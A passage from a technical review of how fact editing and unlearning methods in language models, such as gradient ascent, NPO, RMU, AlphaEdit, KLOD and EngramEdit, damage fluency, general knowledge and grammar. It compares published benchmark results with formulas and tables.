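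Verma and colleagues say they didn't test whether edits damage grammar or word forms in the target language. They also can't rule out that such damage contributes to the poor transfer they observed. An edit that disrupts Hindi word endings could make the new answer less likely even if the fact carried over.

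## What does unlearning damage besides its target?

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen a whole body of material, such as the Harry Potter novels or the biographies of 20 people. Unlike a fact edit, it usually has no replacement answer. For most material, nobody knows how a model that had never seen it would answer, because training one from scratch costs too much.

TOFU, a standard test from 2024, avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. Shi and colleagues introduced another standard test, MUSE, the same year. It rates unlearned models on six desirable properties.

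### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer $y$ to a question $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

over the material that the model should lose. This quantity has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. The downward push on a word's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. It is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, so training keeps pushing at nearly full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

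It also lowers the probability of every word in the answer. "Hina Ameen's maiden book was" contains "book" and "was", which the model needs in other sentences. The formula doesn't determine which words gain the lost probability. After enough training, a few fragments probably become the most likely output in almost any context, and the model repeats them. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA2-7B. When asked for the title of Ameen's book, the model made up the word "Ameermunger" and then kept repeating it.

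Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. If $r$ is the answer's probability divided by its probability in the original model, NPO minimises

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 0.02 once the answer has become 100 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues used, it shrinks much more slowly and is still 0.18 when each word of a ten-word answer has become ten times less likely.

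Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal states instead of its answers. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU minimises

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the residual stream at one layer, $h_0$ is its value in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a constant. On hazardous text, training drives the stream towards a meaningless vector. On other text, it holds the stream in place. Researchers often add a similar protective term to gradient ascent and NPO.

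### Fluency and general knowledge

*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate Llama-2-7B-chat's answers after several methods had made the model forget Harry Potter. The table also shows accuracy on four-choice questions about the books, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU. "Who's Harry Potter" is a 2023 method, and OBLIVIATE is the paper's own.

| Method | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Fluency rating |
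|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 46.4% | 4.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.4% | 26.9% | 1.00 |
| NPO | 30.7% | 44.9% | 2.97 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 33.9% | 43.1% | 3.59 |
| OBLIVIATE | 25.8% | 45.6% | 4.11 |

Gradient ascent destroyed both language and knowledge. After NPO, the fluency rating fell by a quarter and MMLU by only 1.5 points, but this doesn't necessarily mean that language suffered more than knowledge, because the rating covers more than language. Xu and colleagues defined fluency as coherent and precise responses, and the prompts were about Harry Potter, so a vague answer about the forgotten topic would lose points. The variance of the ratings also rose from 0.05 to 2.02 after NPO, which suggests that some answers collapsed while others stayed normal.

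RMU had the opposite effect in Llama-3-8B. Unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material lowered the model's MMLU score from 62.1% to 40.1%, erasing more than half its advantage over guessing, while its fluency rating barely changed (2.97 to 2.96). RMU doesn't always cause such a large loss. In Zephyr-7B, it removed more of the target knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by only one point.

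OBLIVIATE trains the model to give chosen words from the books zero probability. Two protective terms limit the damage. One keeps the model close to copies trained on other documents, and the other preserves its predictions on Wikipedia text. With neither term, MMLU fell to 27.0% and fluency to 1.00. Removing only the term based on other documents gave an MMLU score of 40.4% and fluency of 4.09, while removing only the Wikipedia term gave 44.2% and 3.37. This looks like a rough double dissociation between general knowledge and rated fluency. Xu and colleagues intended the reverse, since they added the Wikipedia term to protect facts. The comparison covers one model and one forgotten topic, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

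Wang and colleagues measured fluency with n-gram entropy, which mainly detects repetition. They tested 13 existing methods and their own, PERMU, on LLaMA2-7B. After the model had unlearned 5% of TOFU, average fluency was 4.31 with gradient ascent, 4.32 with NPO and 4.65 with PERMU. They gave no score for the original model, but a method that only adds an instruction to the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 4.28. Gradient ascent therefore apparently didn't harm the model's writing.

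Gradient ascent hadn't removed much either, and a method that hardly changes a model can easily keep it fluent. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the training so that every method preserved similar general ability, the model trained with gradient ascent still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 83% per token, compared with 15% in a model that had never seen them. PERMU reduced this to 39%.

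PERMU adds noise to the subject's embeddings, as causal tracing does, and trains the model towards the predictions it makes with that noise. According to Wang and colleagues, the noise replaces factual words among the model's top predictions with words that fit the context or the grammar. They illustrated this with predicted words but didn't test grammar. If they are right, hiding the subject removes the fact and leaves the form of the sentence, as expected if recall starts from the subject's representation.

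### Knowledge close to the target

Most tests keep the forgotten topic well apart from other topics. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, that combines them. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, then asks for the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*. A model made to forget Harry Potter should still answer the second question.

The researchers measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the overlap was 0.31 when they asked the harmless question alone and 0.14 when they asked it together with the other question. After gradient ascent on facts about 200 famous people, the overlaps were 0.25 and 0.09.

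Part of this drop may have nothing to do with unlearning. Hu and colleagues compared both answers with the original model's answer to the harmless question alone, and they don't report how the original model scored on the double questions. In one of their examples, the original model explained Euler's theorem in quite different words when another question came first, which would also reduce the overlap.

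In the same example, the model's language broke down but some of its knowledge survived. After unlearning WMDP, the model repeatedly inserted a meaningless string of slashes and asterisks into its explanation of the theorem, though readers could still reconstruct a reasonable answer. When a virology question came first, the model gave no explanation at all.

BLUR also includes MMLU questions in which a term from the forgotten material replaces a wrong option. In an algebra question, for example, "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, replaces one of the wrong numerical answers. The swap lowered accuracy from 61% to 50% in a model treated with RMU, but had little effect after gradient ascent or NPO. RMU trains the model to scramble its internal state when hazardous terms appear, and attention can carry that state to later words. Similarly, fact edits do more harm in prompts that mention the edited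 subject.

These tests can find only the kinds of damage that their designers thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the search in May 2026:

1. Give the original and altered models the same prompts.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses and have it describe how the two models differ.
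3. Show the description to a second language model, which must judge which model wrote each of a new set of responses.
4. Keep the description only if those judgements beat chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B and a version of it that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on personality questions passed, and on average fewer than one of the 15 based on questions about common misconceptions did. But about 10 of the 50 based on prompts that begin a statement about a person or other entity passed. The altered model more often left blanks, repeated the prompt, gave people the wrong roles or wrote vague stories instead of facts, even though the entities had nothing to do with Harry Potter.

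The effect was modest. Pope and colleagues measured it with the AUC, which here is the chance that the judge ranks one response from each model correctly. The descriptions that passed averaged 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, and the best reached 0.644. Ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B produced 37 valid descriptions on the same prompts, with an average AUC of 0.71. The edited model's responses kept returning to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because of the facts the researchers had inserted. A few edits can therefore have wider effects than unlearning seven novels, though the two experiments used different models.

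None of the recurring themes after unlearning concerned grammar. The search would probably have found frequent grammatical errors, since they would make the altered model easy to recognise, but it could easily have missed rare ones.

### Forgetting the form of an answer

A model may seem to have forgotten a fact when it has only lost the usual way of stating it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an unlearned model answered a TOFU question about an author's genre with "travelogue". When they reworded the question, the model gave the right answer, French literature.

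In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues looked at which words unlearning suppresses. TOFU's answers follow templates, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City is" followed by a name. As unlearning went on, the loss grew faster on the template words than on the names, so the model was forgetting the template more than the names.

Damage to template tokens can lower TOFU's probability score even when the name in the answer is unaffected, because the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has eight template tokens and two name tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. If unlearning lowers each template token's probability to 0.1 and leaves the name tokens at 0.9, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.16, which is close to the score of a model that was never trained on the author.

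It may also explain why fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text often recovers some of the lost answers. Hu and colleagues had concluded that text on related topics recovers the most. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter through gradient ascent, training on text about Harry raised the overlap with the original answers from 0.29 to 0.49. Text about wizards in general raised it to 0.35, and meaningless Latin filler had no effect.

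Yoon and colleagues objected that the larger sets of text had also received more training steps. They gave each set the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training. Most of the advantage of related topics then disappeared, and the Latin filler did about as well as the text about Harry.

In one experiment, researchers made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested whether training on harmless text would let it give the authors' full names again. The first set of text had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second set used the same template to ask for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the names, even though the text contained them. Training on the second set restored the names after only a few steps.

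Yoon and colleagues call the cause "syntactic similarity", but their main measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another, so it detects shared wording rather than shared grammar. The result shows that a fact can depend on the phrases around it, but it provides little evidence on whether facts depend on the rules of grammatical agreement.

The damage also fell mainly on questions that shared the template. After unlearning, the model's answers about the 190 authors it was supposed to remember scored only 0.10 for overlap with the right answers, while its answers about the real world scored 0.84. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions about the forgotten authors in many ways before unlearning, the score for the other authors rose to 0.41. The shared template probably explains much of this, but two other factors may also have contributed: the model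 had learned all the invented authors in the same fine-tuning, and the reworded questions made it forget faster, so its weights needed less change.

### Memorised text and the words it shares

Engineers may also want a model to stop reproducing a copyrighted or private passage word for word without losing knowledge of what the passage is about. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that reciting memorised text can depend on states spread across the model and on its general ability to predict language. A model that has memorised a few distinctive words can fill in much of a passage from its ordinary command of English, so there may be no separate copy of the passage to delete.

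Hakimi and colleagues' method, from June 2026, changes what a few MLP neurons add to the residual stream. It picks a word in the passage, finds neurons that promote it, and looks for a change $z$ to each neuron's output weights that lowers the score of that word $s$ alone:

$$\min_z \lVert W_U^\top z - \delta\, e_s \rVert^2$$

The change $z$ shifts the scores of all the words in the vocabulary by $W_U^\top z$. The desired shift is $\delta\, e_s$, which is zero for every word except $s$. The vocabulary has far more words than the stream has dimensions, so no change can produce exactly this shift. As with a fact edit, the change also applies in unrelated sentences.

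The evaluation compared the unlearning method with an earlier one, REVS, on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could continue from memory. It also included standard benchmarks and other contexts in which the suppressed word was the right one. Tests of fact edits usually omit such contexts.

| Method | Passages still recoverable | Damage where the same word was needed |
|---|---|---|
| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% |
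| New method, up to 5 changes per passage | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| New method, up to 20 changes per passage | 2.1% | 53.3% |

With up to five changes per passage, scores on standard benchmarks moved by less than 0.4 points. Those benchmarks would not have revealed that the edited model often failed to use a particular word where it belonged. The method's advantage over REVS did not extend to the three other models tested.

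Damage built up when many passages were unlearned in the same model. After 50 passages, with up to five changes each, perplexity had risen by 1.3 from its starting value of 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 53 on average, and accuracy on factual questions had fallen by 15 points. The rise in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the passages. Long series of fact edits also fail abruptly.

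### Unlearning in one language

If a model stores facts in a form that all its languages share, unlearning a fact in English should also remove it in the others. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Amnesia* by translating TOFU into nine other languages and training Aya-Expanse 8B on all ten versions. They then made the model unlearn two of TOFU's authors in a single language. The table shows the average probability per token of the answers about those two authors after unlearning in English. "Gradient difference" is gradient ascent with an added term that trains the model on the authors it should remember.

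| Tested in | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | Model that never saw the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Farashah and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly stays in the language where it takes place. This fits the NPO results, but gradient difference also removed most of the answers in French, Indonesian and Korean. In English, it made the answers less likely than in a model that had never seen them. It also lowered the probability of English answers about the other authors from 0.98 to 0.74, compared with 0.96 after NPO.

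Unlearning spread more between languages with similar syntax. Across pairs of languages, syntactic distance correlated at 0.35 to 0.40 with how much of the forgotten material survived, more strongly than differences in sound did. But syntactic distance accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation, and languages with similar syntax have other things in common. After unlearning in English, the largest losses were in French and Indonesian, the only other languages in the study that use the Latin alphabet. The authors' names look much the same in all three languages, which could matter as much as syntax.

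Some of the damage was to the model's use of language. After unlearning in French with gradient difference, the model answered a French question by repeating a garbled version of the author's name. After unlearning in Indonesian with the same method, it tended to answer Indonesian questions in English. Perplexity on web text, averaged over the ten languages, rose by 0.55 after unlearning in English and by 1.44 after unlearning in Farsi. Farashah and colleagues scored TOFU by the probability of fixed answers because they judged word-overlap scores to work poorly for languages with many word forms, such as Arabic and Farsi. Their scores would therefore not reflect wrong word endings in text the model generates.

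### Agreement after unlearning

None of these studies tested grammatical agreement directly, with BLiMP or any other set of minimal pairs. TOFU's questions are each about one author, so many of the answers pair a singular subject with "is" or "was". Gradient ascent on these answers makes those verbs less likely after singular subjects, but need not reduce the probability of "are" or "were" by as much. In principle, the model could end up assigning a higher probability to the wrong form. Training on the remaining authors at the same time should counteract this, because their answers use the same verbs.

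Hakimi and colleagues' method avoids that risk, since it doesn't target very common words. But it could still make "writes" less likely without affecting "write", and the model might then produce "write" in a sentence that needs the singular. Their measure of damage doesn't distinguish a wrong verb form from a different word. Minimal pairs built around the suppressed words would tell the two errors apart.

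## Can the damage be prevented?

Engineers try to prevent this damage by restricting how an edit can change the model's weights, or by keeping facts in a separate store and editing only that. If edits do less damage in a model with a separate store, that would fit the view that they damage ordinary models because grammar and facts share machinery. But an edit can also do less damage because it is smaller, or because it avoids the weights and inputs that matter most.

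### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit tries to make each edit have zero overlap with existing knowledge. Fang and colleagues collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the edited layer's output for those keys doesn't change. To meet this condition, they multiply the update by a projection $P$ that removes the directions the preserved keys use.

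For example, suppose all the preserved keys lie on the horizontal axis, like (1, 0), and the edited subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary update would apply 60% of the edit to (1, 0). The projected update responds only to the vertical part of a key, so (1, 0) is unaffected. The edited key's vertical part is 0.8, so the update must be 1.25 times as large to have its full effect. If the edited key were (0.99, 0.14), the update would have to be about seven times as large. Verma and colleagues note that the projection can weaken an edit whose key overlaps heavily with the preserved ones.

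For a series of edits, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, the second protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small.

The guarantee holds only approximately. Real keys use every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat the least-used directions as empty. If the preserved key in the example were (1, 0.05), it would receive about 6% of the edit. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The leakage grew with the number of edits and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projection.

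The projection may not be the main reason AlphaEdit works. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the projection removes only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in a Llama-3-8B layer. When they switched it off, edit success and specificity stayed about the same. Changing $\lambda$, which controls the size of the update, made a large difference. They didn't test general abilities in this comparison, so the few dozen directions could still matter for language.

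### Where AlphaEdit fails

In the original experiments, AlphaEdit preserved scores on six general tests for 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
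| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

GPT-J's recovery is suspicious, because 5,000 more edits shouldn't repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out a fault in the evaluation. The evidence that Llama-3-8B declined is stronger. Its scores on several general tests fell steadily after 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and its MMLU score dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports that Llama 3 collapsed completely after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits.

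AlphaEdit also failed in Gemma-2-2B after 2,000 edits. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so an edit may not have the effect the formula predicts. Phi-3 also scored near chance, but it did before editing too, so its score is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

The most worrying result for language is that Suresh and Hariharan measured a consistency score of only 3.4 for text written by Llama 3 after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while Fang and colleagues had reported 32.4. A fault in the text-generation code explains part of the gap, since the unedited model also scored far too low. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published values, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible. If it was the editing, AlphaEdit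 damages language more than its published fluency scores suggest.

### Protecting the important weights

FisherEdit replaces the projection with a separate penalty for each weight:

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2, \qquad F_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2$$

$L_t$ is the model's loss on example $t$, so $F_{ij}$ is large if a small change to the corresponding weight would strongly affect the loss. Yang and colleagues estimated $F_{ij}$ from 1,000 MMLU questions before editing the model.

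Suppose an edit requires two weights to change by a total of 1, and their importance scores are 9 and 1. A uniform penalty changes each by 0.5, for an estimated disturbance of $9(0.5)^2 + 1(0.5)^2 = 2.5$. The Fisher penalty changes the important weight by 0.1 and the other by 0.9, which reduces the estimated disturbance to 0.9. Its squared changes add up to 0.82 instead of 0.5, so a larger update can do less harm.

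After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity was 75.7% with the Fisher penalty and 72.2% with a uniform one, while the edits worked equally well with both. About half of this 3.5-point advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped giving extra protection to the most important 1% of weights, so a small share of the weights matters disproportionately for unrelated facts.

Perplexity on WikiText rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, an increase of less than 3%, so the model's general language ability clearly didn't collapse. But perplexity is a weak test of grammatical agreement. The importance scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they may miss weights that matter mainly for rare grammatical constructions.

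### Preserving the other words

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) protects the model's predictions instead of particular weights. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer without controlling how this affects other words. KLOD stops once the new answer reaches a chosen probability, usually 0.85, and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other words.

Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 0.6, "German" 0.2, "English" 0.1 and "Dutch" 0.1, and we edit it to answer "English". If the edit raises "English" to 0.85, the other three should split the remaining 0.15 in their old proportions, which gives "French" 0.10, "German" 0.033 and "Dutch" 0.017.

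KLOD also penalises changes to predictions earlier in the prompt. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", it penalises changes to the model's prediction of "is" after the name. This directly discourages an edit from changing the verb form, although Jeong and colleagues didn't design KLOD to protect grammar.

They compared it with other methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LocFT-BF is a recent form of ordinary fine-tuning. The general score averages five tests, including arithmetic and translation.

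| Method | New answer | New answer after rewording | Unrelated answers unchanged | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

KLOD nearly preserved the general score, but more than half of the unrelated answers still changed, and fewer edits carried over to reworded prompts. AlphaEdit did even worse in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave none of the new answers after 3,000 edits. Yang and colleagues had found that after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to that model, nearly all of them worked, but they used an easier test that compared two answers.

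Jeong and colleagues also measured how much editing changed the model's predictions within unrelated prompts, before the answer. The KL divergence was 0.14 with KLOD, 2.48 with LocFT-BF and 3.54 with AlphaEdit. Many of these predictions are of function words and verb forms, so this tests ordinary language more directly than most editing studies do. But KL divergence can't distinguish a grammatical change, such as "is" to "was", from an ungrammatical one.

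### Smaller updates and better-aimed updates

Several of these methods reduce damage without separating facts from anything else. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) confined each edit to the few dimensions that seemed most important for the new fact. This shrank the updates and preserved more than 70% of the general abilities of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B.

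*BetaEdit* reports that protecting earlier edits also helps preserve general abilities. It proposes that an update which avoids earlier keys is less likely to push the weights repeatedly in the same direction, so the total change stays smaller. The proof assumes that edits never pull the weights in opposing directions. Weakening each MEMIT update also reduced the total change, but it made the edits less successful.

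The damage from an edit depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, the researchers added random changes of equal total size to different groups of singular directions in Llama 3's MLP matrices. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced scores on language tasks, including CoLA, while changes to the weakest had little effect. Part of the difference may be because the groups with the strongest directions were smaller, so the same total change was spread over fewer directions. When the researchers kept edits out of the strongest directions, Llama 3 retained an average of 86% of its performance after 10,000 edits.

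Reducing damage doesn't show that a method has separated facts from grammar. The strongest directions may support many abilities, and protecting them would help whether or not grammatical agreement and factual recall have separate circuits.

### Editing a lookup memory

Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a lookup memory alongside their attention heads and MLPs. At each token, the model looks up learned vectors for the short token sequences (n-grams) that end there. For example, at "Alex" in "the employer of Alex", it might look up the vector for "of Alex". The rest of the model then combines these vectors with the context.

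Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edit this memory and leave the rest of the model unchanged:

1. Have the model write several versions of the prompt, since different wordings look up different n-grams.
2. Find a change to the memory's output at the subject that makes the model give the new answer for all of them.
3. Calculate changes to the stored vectors that together produce this output, with larger penalties for short or common n-grams.

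LongCat-Flash-Lite kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests after 5,000 edits. It declined most at recognising paraphrases, perhaps because it can look up different edited vectors for two sentences with the same meaning.

The comparison with other methods in the same model helps to explain why this works. The table gives results after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

| Method | What it changes | New answer | New answer after rewording | Specificity |
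|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | MLP experts | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Memory fine-tuning | vectors used anywhere in the prompt | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
| Memory fine-tuning | vectors used at the subject | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | vectors used at the subject | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Editing the vectors at the subject did far less damage than editing the MLPs, although the edits worked equally often on the original prompts. But editing the vectors for the whole prompt reduced specificity almost as much as editing the MLPs did. A separate memory therefore isn't enough to prevent the damage if the edited entries are also used in many other prompts. Cai and colleagues found that over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the model looked up an edited vector.

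The memory in DeepSeek's Engram model doesn't store only facts either. Switching it off harms factual recall much more than understanding of a supplied text, which is one half of a double dissociation. But the memory could also help with agreement between neighbouring words, since "these students" is an n-gram just as "of Alex" is. It should help less with the verb after "The keys on the cabinet", because "keys" may be too far back to be in the n-gram. The memory might therefore separate local patterns from distant ones rather than facts from grammar.

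### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, separated many facts from the weights during training. They marked facts in Wikipedia text and put 54.6 million of them in a database. Each fact's value appeared in the training text, but the model was not trained to predict it. Instead, the model learned to query the database, for example for Napoleon's birthplace, and continue from the answer.

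Their models had up to 382 million parameters and matched ordinary models of the same size on five language-understanding tasks. In biographies written by the largest model, 31.9% of the statements were supported, compared with 14.0% for its ordinary counterpart. Perplexity was also about 2 points lower on average when the models made their own queries. But the database supplied words that an ordinary model had to predict, so the lower perplexity isn't evidence of better grammar.

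The researchers deleted entries from the database to make the model forget TOFU's fictitious authors, and its performance on other material didn't drop. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports similar results for a later version of the model. That version's factual accuracy fell substantially when the researchers blocked its access to the database, so it depended on the database for facts.

These models still have to fit each fact into a sentence. The database returns a fixed string, which the model inserts into its text. This usually works in English, but in Russian the string would often have the wrong ending.

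### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the weights but controls which weights store it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lets text on a chosen topic update only a reserved set of weights. On other text, the model runs with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. After training, the engineers delete the reserved weights. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) similarly divides each MLP into a part for memorised text and a part for everything else.

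*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to an existing mixture-of-experts model. Further training stores hazardous knowledge in new experts that engineers can remove, while attention and the other shared parts stay frozen. The original experts train on general text without the new ones, which is meant to weaken the hazardous knowledge already stored in them.

Text about viruses also contains agreement, so the reserved weights will learn some grammar. Deleting those weights should do little harm if the remaining weights have learned the same rules from other text. Harm is more likely for words that appear almost only in the virus text, such as the irregular plural of a technical term.

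### What the tests of grammar cover

The main evaluations of these methods also lack a direct test of agreement.

| Study | Closest test of grammar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | CoLA | maintained for 3,000 edits |
| Suresh and Hariharan | CoLA | declined in Llama-3-8B after 5,000 to 7,000 edits |
| Yang and colleagues (*FisherEdit*) | perplexity | rose by less than 3% between 200 and 1,000 edits |
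| Jeong and colleagues | predictions within unrelated prompts | changed much less than with other methods |
| Cai and colleagues | six general tests modelled on AlphaEdit's | average stayed above 96% of its original value |
| Zhao and colleagues | five language-understanding tasks | similar to ordinary models |

### Does less damage mean that sharing was the cause?

The success of a separate store fits the idea that facts and other abilities interfere when they share weights, but the overlap $p$ in the ROME update describes it more simply. A lookup memory changes the model's computation only when a text uses an edited entry, so $p$ is in effect zero for most texts. AlphaEdit is designed to achieve the same result inside an ordinary MLP. Facts and other abilities can overlap in this way without sharing a mechanism, so even if removing the overlap prevents side effects, that doesn't show that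 they shared one.

The results of the memory experiments also have two possible explanations. EngramEdit changes different parameters from an MLP edit, and its changes affect fewer inputs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare EngramEdit and MLP edits that affect the same number of unrelated texts by the same amount, then test agreement. If the MLP edits still did more harm to agreement, the location of the edit would matter in itself.

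Models trained with separate stores show that a model can learn to use language well without holding many specific facts in the same weights, at least at the small scale that Zhao and colleagues tested. The researchers built in this separation, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces it.
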